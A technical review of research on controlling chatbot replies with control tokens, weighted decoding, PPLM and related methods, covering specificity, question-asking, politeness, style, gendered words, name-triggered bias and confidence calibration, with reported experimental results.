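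The version with the specificity token won 56.2% of the time. Weighted decoding won 75.5% with a weight of 4 and 84.1% with a weight of 6. All three results were statistically significant. The most common reason judges gave was that the chatbot offered more information.

The token's narrow range does not seem to explain its poor result, because at these settings the token and the weight of 4 produced almost the same average NIDF. But the chatbot asked questions far less often with the token (16.5%, against 45.5% with the weight), and this side effect may have lost the token some votes. See and colleagues expected a chatbot with both controls to do better than one with either alone, but had no time or budget to evaluate one.

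The most interesting version of the chatbot, which used a weight of 6, scored lower than the baseline for making sense (3.41 against 3.58) and was less fluent.

### The tie with the competition winner

The version of See's LSTM with the question token had a raw engagingness score of 3.1, the same as Lost in Conversation, which won the ConvAI2 competition. The winner was a larger Transformer pretrained on about 985 million words of books, while See's LSTM was pretrained on about 79 million words of Twitter messages, about one twelfth as much data.

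The two scores came from separate studies with different crowdworkers, and See cautioned that they show only that the chatbots were roughly similar in quality. *ACUTE-EVAL* later compared the two directly. Lost in Conversation beat the question-token chatbot by only 52% to 48%, so they were still nearly tied. But when each chatbot talked to a copy of itself, judges preferred Lost in Conversation's conversations by 66% to 34%.

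The same test gives somewhat better evidence that the controls helped. Judges found the question-token chatbot more engaging than the repetition-controlled one by 58% to 42%. They preferred a version called "Interesting", apparently the one that used weighted decoding for specificity, by 66% to 34%.

The near-human score was less robust. Judges preferred people to the question-token chatbot by 71% to 29%, but preferred them to the "Interesting" chatbot by only 52% to 48%. One possible reason is that the question-token chatbot used the same greeting and reply in nearly all its conversations with itself, a repetition that a crowdworker who chats with it once can't notice.

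See suspected that the human scores in the original study were too low. Crowdworkers who chat for money as an invented character seemed to her less engaging than people who chat for fun, and she doubted that the crowdworkers were good judges of engagingness.

### A wider range of specificity

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Control the Specificity in Neural Response Generation*, had already trained a network to control specificity and got much larger effects. They used 3.8 million pairs of posts and comments from Sina Weibo, a Chinese social network. The data included generic replies such as "Must support! Cheer!", which appeared under 1,216 different posts.

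Their control was a number s, anywhere from 0 (most general) to 1 (most specific), instead of a token from a fixed set. For each word w, the network learned a second number, Ψ(w), which represents how specific the word is. The probability of the next word then had two parts:

P(w) = β × P_M(w) + γ × P_S(w)

P_M(w) is the usual probability, which depends on the conversation. P_S(w) is a bell curve that is highest when Ψ(w) equals s:

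P_S(w) = (1 / (√(2π) σ)) × exp( −(Ψ(w) − s)² / (2σ²) )

Here σ sets the width of the curve, and β and γ set how much each part counts. Since P_S depends only on the word and on s, for a given s it raises or lowers the probability of the same words in every conversation. The design therefore combines features of the two methods that See and colleagues compared. The network learns the control from labelled examples, as with a token, but the control acts directly on individual words, as in weighted decoding.

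Whether this worked depended on the choice of label. Zhang and colleagues first labelled each reply by how rarely the whole reply occurred in the data, and changing s then had almost no effect. A bland reply can also be rare if its exact wording is unusual, so this was a poor measure of specificity. They next labelled each reply by its rarest word, reasoning that one specific word is enough to make a reply specific. "I love bluegrass" gets its label from "bluegrass" alone under this rule, whereas in See's average the common words "I" and "love" lower the score.

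With the second label, the replies to the test posts contained 1,038 different words at s = 0 and 11,588 at s = 1. For a post about a tent with three rooms, the chatbot's reply was "Really?" at s = 0 and a question about the brand at s = 1.

Three experienced Weibo users rated replies to 300 posts:

| Version | Informative | Acceptable but trivial | Irrelevant or ungrammatical |
|---|---|---|---|
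| Ordinary network | 29.3% | 25.3% | 45.4% |
| s = 0 | 14.3% | 46.4% | 39.3% |
| s = 0.5 | 20.6% | 40.2% | 39.2% |
| s = 1 | 42.5% | 14.3% | 43.2% |

Raising s turned trivial replies into informative ones, but about 40% of replies were bad at every setting. Raters judged single replies, so the test can't show whether a whole conversation with the most specific version would be pleasant or exhausting.

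### Do people want this many questions in real use?

See and colleagues warned that their result on questions might not carry over to ordinary life. PersonaChat participants are told to get to know each other, which invites questions, and the chats lasted only six turns. Nobody seems to have tested their token with the general public. However, several teams studied question-asking in the Alexa Prize, a competition in which owners of Amazon's voice devices talk to university chatbots for as long as they like.

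Stanford's entry, Chirpy Cardinal, relied heavily on questions. For one part of the chatbot, *Neural Generation Meets Real People* (2020) describes a method that used neither tokens nor weighted decoding. The network generated 20 possible replies, and the system usually picked one that contained a question. If fewer than a third contained one, the system chose a reply without a question, on the assumption that a question would not fit, and ended that part of the conversation. These discussions lasted 2.75 chatbot messages on average. Most longer ones became incoherent because the chatbot eventually asked a question that made no sense.

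The Stanford AI Lab later reported that the chatbot asked a question on every turn to keep the conversation moving, and that users made complaints such as "you ask too many questions". Redundant questions were also among the network's most common errors, so some of the annoyance may have been about the quality of the questions rather than their number.

Hardy, Paranjape and Manning (2021), in *Effective Social Chatbot Strategies for Increasing User Initiative*, removed questions from 0%, 33%, 66% or 100% of Chirpy Cardinal's replies, leaving only statements, in the parts of the chatbot that allowed it. Users took more initiative as more questions were removed, and replacing questions with statements made their messages 23% longer on average. These results don't show whether users enjoyed the conversations more. The competition collected only one optional rating per conversation, which Hardy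 and colleagues considered too noisy to rely on.

Two other teams did compare users' ratings. *Alquist 2.0* (2020) reports a test of two openings, one with three short question dialogues, such as "What are your hobbies?", and one with eight. Each opening was tested in about 900 rated conversations, and the results were nearly identical on every measure, including conversation length, which the team had expected the extra questions to increase.

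In *Let's Get Personal*, Bowden and Walker (2023) gave their chatbot playful questions to ask, such as whether the user would rather own a lion or a gorilla. Users rated the chatbot 3.71 out of 5 with the "would you rather" questions and 3.78 without them. They rated it 3.70 with open-ended hypothetical questions and 3.72 without them. Neither difference was statistically significant. The full comparison does not support the paper's conclusion that playful questions improved both ratings and length.

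Ratings were higher only in conversations that contained several of the questions. Those with at least two "would you rather" questions had an average rating of 4.27, but they also lasted 58 exchanges, compared with 22 in the group without such questions. The chatbot could ask only one question of each kind per topic, so a user had to stay for at least two topics to hear two of them. People who were already enjoying the conversation were more likely to stay that long. Bowden and Walker compared them with everyone in the other group, including those who had left early.

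## How well did tokens set a chatbot's style?

Style tokens changed how chatbots talked, but people did not reliably notice. In the largest experiment, which used 217 styles, people who chatted with the bot and then picked its style from five options were right less than half the time. An earlier experiment with a single quality, politeness, produced much clearer results.

### Turning politeness up and down

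Niu and Bansal (2018), in *Polite Dialogue Generation Without Parallel Data*, wanted to build a polite chatbot but had no conversations labelled for politeness. They had 245,000 exchanges from film scripts, along with requests by Wikipedia editors and Stack Exchange users that people had rated as polite or rude. They trained a classifier on the requests and used it to score each film line from 0 (rude) to 1 (polite). Most scores looked sensible, but "they were in a car accident" got 0.10.

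See and colleagues had sorted their scores into buckets and given each bucket its own token. Niu and Bansal used a single politeness label and changed its strength. A network represents a label as a list of learned numbers, e, and they multiplied that list by the reply's score, s:

label input = s × e

In training, s is the classifier's score for the human reply. When the chatbot is in use, the developer picks s. If s is 1, the network receives the label at full strength, and if s is 0, it receives only zeros.

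Crowdworkers rated the replies from 1 (rude) to 5 (polite). The last column shows the ratings for an earlier version that used three labels, for scores above 0.8, between 0.2 and 0.8, and below 0.2.

| Setting | One scaled label | Three separate labels |
|---|---|---|
| Polite | 3.70 | 3.52 |
| Neutral | 3.15 | 3.09 |
| Rude | 1.19 | 2.93 |

The rude setting hardly worked with separate labels, but with the scaled label it brought ratings close to the bottom of the scale. This may be because a separate label covers a range of scores and treats 0.19 the same as 0.01, so the rude label mixes curt lines with real insults. The polite setting moved ratings much less in both versions. Niu and Bansal point out that some messages leave little room for politeness. For example, the natural answer to "What's your name?" is just a name.

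The polite setting did not make the conversation noticeably worse. In a separate test, the plain chatbot scored 3.11 for politeness and 3.42 for quality, while the chatbot with the label scored 3.63 for politeness and 3.39 for quality. Politeness alone is easy to achieve. A system that always picked one of ten stock phrases, such as "no problem", scored 3.66 for politeness but only 2.99 for quality.

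Niu and Bansal also tried reinforcement learning, rewarding the chatbot when the classifier scored its replies as polite. This version scored 3.50 for politeness, statistically the same as the version with the label, and 3.54 for quality. But it could only be polite, and they would have had to reverse the reward and train another network to get a rude one. With the label, a single network covered the whole range from rude to polite.

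### The 217 styles

Smith and colleagues tried to control a far larger set of styles, taken from the picture conversations in *Image Chat* (2018). Each crowdworker there was randomly assigned one of 215 styles, and two more appear in a handful of examples, for a total of 217. The list includes "sympathetic" and "witty", but also "rustic", "money-minded" and "morbid". Such styles might make a chatbot more enjoyable, since *Open-Domain Conversational Agents* (2020) reports that people found picture captions written with a personality more engaging than neutral ones 64.5% of the time.

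About 51% of the labels that Smith and colleagues' classifier gave to BlenderBot's four text-only datasets were positive styles, 20% were neutral and 29% were negative. The classifier labeled 17.5% of Wizard of Wikipedia "knowledgeable". Smith and colleagues kept this imbalance because they wanted the training data to resemble natural conversation, so the chatbot was trained on far more examples of some styles than of others.

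### Why some training examples had no style token

They then fine-tuned three versions of the same 2.7-billion-parameter network. C100 received the style token with every training example, C75 with a random 75% of examples, and C0 with none.

C75 was meant for developers who sometimes want a style and sometimes don't. C100 was fine-tuned only on conversations with a style token, so it may do worse when the token is missing. To test this, Smith and colleagues had the chatbots reply without a token and computed the perplexity of those replies with a separate, smaller BlenderBot. Lower perplexity means that this model assigned the replies a higher probability. The perplexity was 3.63 for C0, 3.76 for C75 and 4.03 for C100, so C75's increase over C0 was about a third of C100's.

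C75's advantage was smaller when the chatbots predicted human replies in Blended Skill Talk without a token, with perplexities of 9.93, 10.15 and 10.29. But people who chatted with C75 without a token liked it as much as C0. They rated its humanness 4.10 out of 5, against 4.06 for C0, and its engagingness 4.08, against 4.04.

*Multi-Modal Open-Domain Dialogue* (2020) describes a different way to avoid a strong style. Its chatbot had learned to discuss pictures only with a style token, and a chatbot that is playful about every picture seems contrived. The researchers therefore replaced the specific style with "positive/neutral" or "negative" for 75% of the training images. When a developer sets "positive/neutral", the replies are unlikely to be negative but have no single strong style. Leaving the token out, as with C75, doesn't exclude the negative styles. Human judges detected no loss in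 the chatbot's ability to talk about a picture.

### How often the replies had the right style

Smith and colleagues gave the chatbots conversations from Blended Skill Talk, set a target style for each reply, and checked whether the classifier assigned that style to the reply. They chose target styles either in proportion to their frequency in training or all equally often, with about 21,500 replies for each method. In a separate test, crowdworkers chatted with a version of the chatbot and then guessed its style from five options.

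| Version | Classifier, styles as frequent as in training | Classifier, all styles equally frequent | People choosing among five |
|---|---|---|---|
| C100 with token | 27.8% | 14.0% | 41.3% |
| C75 with token | 23.2% | 11.7% | 34.9% |
| C75 without token | 1.3% | 0.5% | 18.2% |
| C0 | 1.4% | 0.5% | 14.2% |

Adding the token made the chatbots match the target style at least 15 times as often, according to the classifier. Without it, they did so about as often as chance would predict.

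Common styles worked much better than rare ones, which is why the first column is about twice the second. For C75, the correlation between a style's share of the training data and its success rate was 0.66. Positive styles succeeded 14.7% of the time, neutral ones 12.1% and negative ones 9.2%. This fits the earlier point that a network can learn a token's rare values badly with little effect on its average loss. Smith and colleagues suggest that repeating the examples of rare styles in training would help.

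The human figures look better than the classifier's, but guessing alone would give 20%. Suppose people recognized the style in a share k of the conversations and guessed at random in the rest. For C100,

k + (1 − k)/5 = 0.413

which gives k = 0.27. For C75, k is 0.19. On this reckoning, people recognized the style in about a quarter of conversations with C100 and a fifth of those with C75.

The test also used only ten styles, all very common in the training data and none of them synonyms, so people would probably have done worse with the full list. But Smith and colleagues left out "curious" and "questioning", which people might have spotted just from the number of questions the chatbot asked.

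C75's humanness rating fell from 4.10 without the style token to 3.77 with it, a statistically significant drop. Ratings for empathy, relevance and engagingness did not change significantly. But each version had only 110 to 130 conversations, and the ratings had standard errors of about 0.1, so the test could easily have missed a small drop. For example, C100 was rated 3.87 for engagingness, compared with 4.04 for C0.

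### Two rival methods

Smith and colleagues compared the tokens with two other methods. The first, retrieve-and-style-transfer, searches the training data for a human reply that suits the conversation. A second network then receives the conversation, the retrieved reply and the target style, and writes the final reply. Supplying a relevant reply was meant to let the second network focus on style.

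In practice, the retrieved reply made the network worse at matching the target style. On Blended Skill Talk conversations, this method matched the style 3.3% of the time, compared with 5.7% for a network that had the same training but no retrieved reply. Sometimes the network copied the retrieved reply. In one conversation, that reply said that the weekend had been "pretty okay" and asked about the user's. Under the token "rustic", the chatbot repeated it word for word and added, "(I live in the country)".

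The second rival was the plug-and-play language model, or PPLM, which Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Plug and Play Language Models*. PPLM leaves the language model as it is and uses a small classifier to steer it while it writes. As the model reads a text, it stores activations, H, which are the internal numbers that its next words depend on. From these, the classifier estimates how likely the text is to have the desired attribute, a. PPLM works out which change to the activations would raise that estimate most, and takes a small step in that direction:

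ΔH ← ΔH + α × ∇ log P(a | H + ΔH) / ‖∇ log P(a | H + ΔH)‖^γ

Here ΔH is the total change so far, ∇ marks the direction of steepest increase, α sets the size of the step, and γ sets how far the step depends on the steepness. After three to ten steps, the model picks the next word, and the process repeats for the following word. These steps alone would soon produce nonsense that scores well on the classifier, so PPLM also keeps the word probabilities close to those of the unaltered model.

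Besides adjusting the model's activations, PPLM can write several texts and keep the one the classifier scores highest. Combining the two steps worked much better than either alone. Dathathri and colleagues asked human annotators whether texts had the intended positive or negative sentiment. The plain model's texts did 19.3% of the time. Adjusting the activations raised this to 39.6%, picking the best of several texts raised it to 41.5%, and doing both raised it to 73.7%. CTRL, the large model trained with control codes, scored 76.7%.

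Smith and colleagues built PPLM on top of C0 and compared it with C75:

| Task | Method | Correct attribute | Time per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two sentiments | C75 | 82.2% | 3.0 seconds |
| Two sentiments | PPLM | 76.7% | 69.4 seconds |
| 217 styles | C75 | 7.1% | 1.7 seconds |
| 217 styles | PPLM | 1.7% | 45.6 seconds |

(For the sentiment test, they fine-tuned both networks on film reviews. C75's 7.1% is lower than its earlier 11.7% partly because each reply in this test had to start with the first three words of the human reply, whatever their style.)

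PPLM was nearly competitive at controlling two sentiments but had little effect with 217 styles, where adjusting the activations raised its accuracy only from 0.46% to 0.69%. These adjustments depend on a classifier, and a small one probably guides them poorly when the styles are as similar as "kind" and "caring".

PPLM's main advantage is that it doesn't require retraining the chatbot. For the two sentiments, its classifier took 0.4 hours to train, against 10.5 hours for C75. With 217 styles, the classifier took longer than C75 (13.5 hours against 9.6), but used much less memory. PPLM can also apply a style at any strength, or steer away from one. An ordinary style token has no such setting, although Niu and Bansal's scaled label does.

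PPLM's wait of 45 seconds or more for each reply is a serious problem in a chatbot. To avoid it, Madotto, Ishii and colleagues (2020), in *Plug-and-Play Conversational Models*, used PPLM to generate a set of replies with each of six attributes, such as "negative" or "sport", then trained a small add-on module for each attribute on those replies. The modules were about 1,200 times as fast as PPLM, and people judged that their replies fitted the attribute better. Like the token method, this approach trains on examples of the attribute, but it uses PPLM to generate them.

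### Scoring replies with the classifier that made the labels

Smith and colleagues used the same style classifier to label the training data and to score the chatbot's replies, so the accuracy figures measure how often the classifier assigned a reply the intended style, which may differ from how often a person would.

Under the token "witty", the chatbot learns from replies that the classifier labelled witty. A perfectly trained chatbot would therefore produce only replies that the classifier labels witty, and it would score 100% even if no person found them funny. So C100's 14.0% measures how well the network learned the classifier's categories, not how well those categories match people's idea of the styles. That match was loose, since the classifier named the assigned style for only 13.0% of human messages in Image-Chat.

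On Image-Chat conversations, with all styles equally frequent, C100's replies matched the target style 18.4% of the time. The chatbot scored higher than the people who had been asked to write in those styles, more likely because it had learned the features that the classifier relies on than because it was better at the styles.

The same effect may exaggerate the benefit of labelling the text datasets. The network that learned its styles directly from Image-Chat crowdworkers scored 5.7% on Blended Skill Talk conversations, while C100 scored at least 14.0%. Some of that improvement is probably real, since C100 had seen style tokens in text-only chat. But C100, unlike the other network, had also learned from the scorer's labels.

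Madotto and colleagues used two classifiers to check whether replies had the right attribute: the one that steered PPLM and a separate one trained on other data. For PPLM, 73.3% of replies had the right attribute according to the first classifier and 49.5% according to the second. For the add-on modules, the figures were 96.5% and 70.0%.

Even an independent classifier can greatly overcount texts in the target style. Dathathri and colleagues tested a language model that other researchers had trained with reinforcement learning to write positive text. A classifier trained on film reviews labelled 77.8% of the model's texts as positive, but human annotators, who could also answer "neither", labelled only 13.3% as positive.

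The human test is therefore the best evidence that Smith and colleagues' tokens worked. The crowdworkers had no connection with the classifier, and they too identified the target style far more often when the chatbot had a style token.

### Is a style a tone, a persona or a choice of words?

*Open-Domain Conversational Agents* distinguishes a persona made of tastes and interests, such as loving horror movies, from personality traits that show in how someone behaves, and gives Image-Chat as an example of the second. Smith and colleagues' chatbot did not separate the two, and they describe what it learned as a mixture of persona traits, moods, tones and preferences for certain words.

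In the sample replies, the "knowledgeable" token changed the chatbot's manner of speaking. When a user claimed to have seen a red-haired mermaid in Mexico, the chatbot answered, "Red hair is a recessive allele on chromosome 16." The "money-minded" and "businesslike" tokens changed the facts that the chatbot invented about itself. When a user asked whether its children were well behaved, the "money-minded" chatbot said yes, and that it didn't have to pay for daycare. When another remarked that infidelity was a huge problem in the city, the "businesslike" chatbot said that it worked in finance and saw it all the time.

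Part of the reason for controlling style was to give a chatbot a more consistent character. A "businesslike" token sets the general type of character but leaves the biographical details open. In other samples with the same token, the chatbot was an accountant, worked at a bakery, or had studied business administration and hoped to become a CEO. To keep such details consistent within a conversation, a developer would need something else, such as a written persona.

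Sometimes the token changed only a few words. When a user said that they spoke only English, the replies under "miserable", "contemptible" and "businesslike" all began with the chatbot saying that it too spoke only English and had moved to the country at 14. Only the endings differed, with the chatbot adding that it had never learned another language, had never looked back, or had come to work in a restaurant. Madotto and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their modules, which reused a few words such as "horrible" and "worst" in negative replies and "wonderful" in positive ones. They found that this also made the replies less fluent, because the words didn't fit every conversation.

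Styles that depend on the conversation are harder to produce with control tokens. Whether a reply is sarcastic depends on what it responds to. For example, the chatbot set to "sarcastic" told a fan of the game God of War, "Oh that's a good one." The classifier's style labels may be part of the reason. Giving the classifier the previous message as well as the reply raised its accuracy only from 12.6% to 13.0%, so it must have relied almost entirely on the reply's own words.

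### Several attributes at once

A developer may want a reply that is cheerful and also asks a question. The obvious method is to attach one token for each attribute, but the number of combinations grows quickly, and many will be rare or absent in the training data.

Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Seen to Unseen*, tested combinations of labels that were absent from training. Each reply in their conversations had one label for its emotion and another for its function, such as informing or asking. They trained on 18 combinations and held back six. With control tokens, the emotion was right 71.3% of the time for familiar combinations and 67.3% for new ones. For function, accuracy fell from 43.2% to 33.5%, not far above the 27.8% of a chatbot with no control. The network had apparently learned some combinations as wholes.

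Zeng and colleagues' remedy was to change the training loss. The ordinary loss doesn't check whether the network follows its tokens, so they added a term that does:

extra loss = −log [ P(y | x, c) / ( P(y | x, c) + Σ_c′ P(y | x, c′) ) ]

Here c is the correct combination for the human reply y, and each c′ is a wrong one. The term is small only if the reply is much more likely under the correct combination than under the wrong ones. Their network also processed the labels differently. With new combinations, it got the emotion right in 70.7% of replies and the function right in 39.0%. Without the extra term, it got 60.4% and 38.1%, so the term mainly helped with emotion.

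These scores come from classifiers. Zeng and colleagues found that such scores correlate moderately at best with human judgments, at 0.52 for emotion and 0.39 for function.

Tokens can also look more effective than they are if the test asks only for what the chatbot was likely to say anyway. Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2023), in *Semantic Space Grounded Weighted Decoding for Multi-Attribute Controllable Dialogue Generation*, used tokens to set the gender style, the emotion and the presence of a question in Chinese conversations. They first took the target attributes from the human reply in each conversation. The chatbot with tokens then matched the emotion 77.5% of the time, but a chatbot with no control already matched it 46.3% of the time, because the conversation often suggests the emotion. Next they took 100 conversations and asked for each of eight emotions in turn, whether it suited the conversation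 or not. Accuracy with tokens dropped to 43.4%. (ChatGPT, following a written instruction, managed 30.0%.)

Smith and colleagues' figures don't have this weakness, since they chose their target styles without regard to the conversation.

Zhang, Wu and Zhu also scored replies with the classifiers that had labelled the training data, but this seems to have done little harm here. In the first test, two human judges put the tokens' emotion accuracy at 82%, slightly above the classifier's figure. The emotion classifier was right 94% of the time on its own test data, so its labels were much more accurate than those of a classifier that has to choose among 217 styles.

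Their own method, DASC, did better on arbitrary emotions, at 65.4%. It is a form of weighted decoding in which the network learns the features. DASC gives each attribute and word a position in a shared space, then makes words close to the desired attributes more likely. To combine attributes, it averages their positions. When asked for both fear and liking in a conversation about horror films, it replied that it liked them too but was too scared to watch them.

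DASC's stronger control had the familiar drawback of making replies less sensible. On the arbitrary emotions, human judges rated its replies 2.82 for sensibleness on a four-point scale, compared with 3.00 for the chatbot with tokens. They rated DASC's replies more interesting, at 2.08 compared with 1.91.

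## Could tokens control gendered words, stated confidence and fidelity to sources?

Control tokens worked much better on these attributes than on most styles. With the right token, a chatbot almost stopped using gendered words, sounded sure or unsure on demand, and kept closer to a source text. Rules and classifiers could detect these attributes fairly reliably, so their labels were more accurate than the style labels. But the attributes often only approximated what developers wanted, since a reply without gendered words can still be biased and a confident tone helps only if the answer is right.

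### Gendered words in a fantasy game

Dinan and colleagues tested their gender tokens on LIGHT because it was the most male-dominated of six dialogue datasets. In LIGHT, 73% of gendered words were male, compared with 50% in ConvAI2. A chatbot trained on LIGHT exaggerated the imbalance. Even when the human reply contained only female words, 78% of the chatbot's gendered words were male. For example, when an angel introduced herself as Abigail, the chatbot replied that its name was also Abigail and that it was the king.

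The table compares the plain chatbot to one trained with tokens for the four bins of gendered words. "Gendered" is the share of the chatbot's words that were gendered, and "male" is the share of those gendered words that were male.

| Human reply contains | Plain: gendered | Plain: male | Token: gendered | Token: male |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2.37% | 88% | 0.14% | 69% |
| Only male words | 3.66% | 90% | 5.83% | 98% |
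| Only female words | 2.44% | 78% | 4.80% | 3% |
| Both | 3.05% | 80% | 4.05% | 46% |

Even the token for "both" worked, although it is the rarest of the four.

In this test, the token matched the bin of the human reply, which gave the chatbot information about that reply that the plain chatbot lacked. A developer would instead fix the token at "neither", the neutral setting, as Dinan and colleagues did with a model that combined the tokens with extra training data. At most 0.24% of that model's words were gendered, whatever the human reply contained. Its F1 score was 11.61, slightly above the plain chatbot's 11.42.

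Part of the extra data was a copy of every dialogue that contained gendered words, with each such word swapped for its counterpart, such as "grandfather" for "grandmother". The rest was 507 new dialogues based on a more balanced set of characters.

A safety classifier flagged 10.37% of the combined model's replies as offensive, compared with 14.25% for the plain chatbot and 13.0% for the human replies. This difference can't be attributed to the tokens alone. Dinan and colleagues had told the crowdworkers who invented new characters to avoid hateful, offensive or stereotypical descriptions, and had asked those who wrote the new dialogues to assume that men and women were equals. They did not report the offensiveness of a model that used only the tokens.

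The human test also used the combined model. With the token set to neutral, judges found it harder to guess the speaker's gender than with the plain chatbot, and they found the conversations just as engaging.

### The same tokens on BlenderBot

Xu and colleagues' replication gives better evidence about the tokens because it left out Dinan's extra dialogues. They fine-tuned BST 2.7B with the four gender tokens and had it reply to Reddit threads. The perplexities in the last column come from crowdsourced conversations.

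| Version | Replies with male words | Replies with female words | Flagged as offensive | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BST 2.7B | 10.4% | 2.7% | 10.0% | 8.8 |
| Neutral token | 4.4% | 1.5% | 5.3% | 9.7 |
| Male token | 36.8% | 2.0% | 8.6% | 9.9 |
| Female token | 2.7% | 39.7% | 9.8% | 9.9 |
| Token for both | 29.2% | 27.6% | 9.6% | 10.3 |

The neutral token roughly halved the share of flagged replies. The other three settings of the same network left the share close to the original 10.0%, so the extra fine-tuning alone can't explain the drop. Replies that don't mention men or women are probably less likely to insult them. A "Safe" token on the same base model had a smaller effect, with 8.0% of replies flagged.

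The conversation still influenced the chatbot's choice of words. In the politer ConvAI2 conversations, only 0.8% of replies generated with the neutral token contained male words.

Some of the rise in perplexity is unsurprising, because the neutral token makes words such as "he" or "mother" less likely, and some of the human replies the model had to predict contained them. Judges split 50 to 50 on whether the neutral version or BST 2.7B was more engaging. Xu and colleagues therefore recommended the method for any chatbot, although it did almost nothing against users who tried to provoke unsafe replies.

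*Multi-Modal Open-Domain Dialogue* describes another use of the neutral token, in a chatbot that could misgender a person in a picture. In ConvAI2 conversations, the token cut the share of replies with male words from 6.25% to 0.65% and the share with female words from 3.90% to 0.85%. Judges again split 50 to 50 on engagingness.

This chatbot could take a gender token and a style token together, and the neutral gender token reduced offensiveness most when the style was already fairly harmless. Adding it to the style "relaxed" lowered the share of opening comments on pictures flagged as offensive from 16.9% to 7.3%. Adding it to "cruel" lowered the share only from 98.8% to 95.2%, and adding it in a version with a general "negative" setting raised the share from 67.2% to 72.0%.

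### Do fewer gendered words mean less bias?

A reply labelled neutral can still be biased. Dinan and colleagues give the example of a girl in LIGHT whose character description includes "I regularly clean and cook dinner." They consider the line biased, but it contains no gendered words, so a reply with the same wording would get the neutral label.

A gender-neutral token could also discourage harmless words and miss biased ones. In *Mitigating Gender Bias for Neural Dialogue Generation with Adversarial Learning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020) distinguish reasonable signs of gender, such as calling a woman an actress, from biased ones. When their example chatbot received the same message about a man and about a woman, it replied that he would be a great guest and that she was probably a little jealous. A neutral token would discourage "she" and "actress" but not "jealous", which is the biased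 word. Liu and colleagues argue that a fair chatbot should keep the reasonable signs, since otherwise its replies become less varied and sometimes absurd.

Dinan and colleagues suggest replacing the word list with a classifier for sexism or bias. This would bring the label closer to the real goal, but it would also reintroduce the labelling errors that weakened the style tokens. They describe sexism as very hard to define clearly, let alone measure at scale.

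Even a good score on a broader measure would not prove that a model is free of gender bias. *Identifying and Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models* (2019) states that its corrected models very probably still contain significant bias that its measure can't detect.

### Bias triggered by a name

Smith and Williams (2021), in *Hi, my name is Martha*, studied a kind of bias that a list of gendered words would mostly miss. They had two copies of BST 2.7B talk to each other, one of which opened by giving a name. The chatbots used words such as "mall", "fashion" and "romance" more often after women's names, and words such as "finance", "poker" and "engineering" more often after men's names.

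Smith and Williams count any such difference as bias, while acknowledging that some users might want a chatbot to respond to their identity. They tried two kinds of token, and trained the chatbot further on its own conversations with each. For one kind, a classifier guessed whether a man or a woman was speaking or being spoken to, and a line got the label "neutral" if the classifier was unsure. The other kind relied on how often each word w occurred after names of the relevant gender:

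R(w) = (frequency of w in conversations with that gender's names) / (frequency of w in all conversations)

A line got the label "bias" if the average R of its words was above 1.008, and "no_bias" otherwise. Suppose "mall" is 1.2 times as common after women's names as it is overall, and the other 19 words in a line have an R of 1. The average is then 1.01, so "mall" alone is enough to get the line labelled "bias".

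The tokens were compared with two other methods. Name scrambling trains the chatbot on conversations in which a random name has replaced the original one. Unlikelihood training penalizes the chatbot for words it overuses with one gender.

In the table, "classifier bias" is how many percentage points above 50% a classifier scored when predicting the gender from the conversation. "Word differences" measures how much the chatbot's word choice differed after men's and women's names. The last column shows the results of the same classifier test for openings that state the gender, such as "I am an elderly woman", instead of giving a name.

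| Version | Classifier bias | Word differences | Classifier bias, stated gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| BST 2.7B | 1.40 | 0.098 | 2.92 |
| Further training, no token | 1.10 | 0.103 | 2.47 |
| "Neutral" token | 0.89 | 0.215 | 2.85 |
| "No_bias" token | 0.12 | 0.150 | 1.75 |
| Name scrambling | 0.15 | 0.035 | 2.32 |
| Unlikelihood training | 0.34 | 0.074 | 1.26 |

The "no_bias" token nearly eliminated the bias triggered by names, as measured by the classifier. But both tokens increased the differences in word use. Smith and Williams suggest that tokens are an indirect method, because the network has to learn which features of a line go with the label.

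The definition of "no_bias" may also have contributed, because it covers both lines with an even choice of words and lines full of words that are unusually rare for that gender. A chatbot that learned from such lines could overcorrect and talk less about fashion with women than with men. This explanation fits the classifier's slightly negative bias (−0.20) for the speaker who responded to the name, which means it predicted the wrong gender slightly more often than the right one.

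The token did not make the chatbot less pleasant to talk to. Judges who compared the speakers who gave their names preferred the "no_bias" version to the original by 56% to 44%, a statistically significant difference.

### Making confidence match accuracy

BST 2.7B could sound certain when it was wrong. When someone asked it whether a kilogram of feathers or a kilogram of stone was heavier, it chose feathers, "because they are heavier than a kilogram of any other material." Mielke, Szlam and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration*, tested it on trivia questions without letting it look anything up. It answered only 4.8% correctly. About 29% of its answers sounded confident, and about 14% of those were correct.

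Mielke and colleagues used three tokens, one each for answers that admit ignorance, express doubt and sound confident. People labelled 2,000 of the chatbot's answers, and a classifier trained on these labels then labelled the chatbot's answers to 25,000 more questions. The classifier could reliably tell confident answers from the rest, though it often confused doubt with admitted ignorance. Phrases such as "I'm not sure" indicated an answer's tone.

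The tokens controlled the tone almost perfectly. With the "confident" token, people judged 96.5% of answers confident, and with the "doubt" token only 0.7%. But changing the tone often changed the answer too. Of the questions that BST 2.7B had answered correctly, only 57% still got a correct answer with the "confident" token. Mielke and colleagues therefore retrained the network, giving it the original answer and a token for keeping the content the same, which raised the figure to 88%.

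A fixed token could not make the stated confidence match the accuracy of the answers. When every answer carried the "confident" token, only 7.9% of the confident-sounding answers were correct. The network had learned how to sound confident, but the token held no information about whether a particular answer was likely to be correct. A developer can choose one setting for specificity or gendered words and keep it for the whole conversation, but the right level of confidence changes from one answer to the next.

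So Mielke and colleagues added a second model, called a calibrator, to choose the token. They trained it on the chatbot's answers to 50,000 questions, which a program had marked as correct if they contained an accepted answer. The calibrator receives the question, the answer and the chatbot's internal numbers for both, and estimates the probability that the answer is correct. The rule is then:

token = "confident" if P(correct | question, answer) > 0.375, otherwise "doubt"

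The cutoff of 0.375 made the confident answers as accurate as possible on a separate set of questions. In the complete process, BST 2.7B answers the question, the calibrator estimates whether the answer is correct, and the retrained chatbot rewrites the answer in the chosen tone.

With this process, 38.9% of confident answers were correct, up from 13.7%, mainly because the chatbot became much more cautious. Out of 3,793 answers, the number that sounded confident fell from 1,062 to 72. About 28 of those 72 were correct, compared with about 145 of BST 2.7B's 1,062. Most of the new chatbot's correct answers therefore expressed doubt.

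Its overall accuracy barely changed, at 5.1%. When someone asked what kind of animal a frogmouth is, BST 2.7B stated it was a kind of amphisbaenian, a legless reptile, that lives in fresh water. The new version said it wasn't sure but thought it was a freshwater fish. A frogmouth is a bird, so both were wrong, but the second answer was less misleading.

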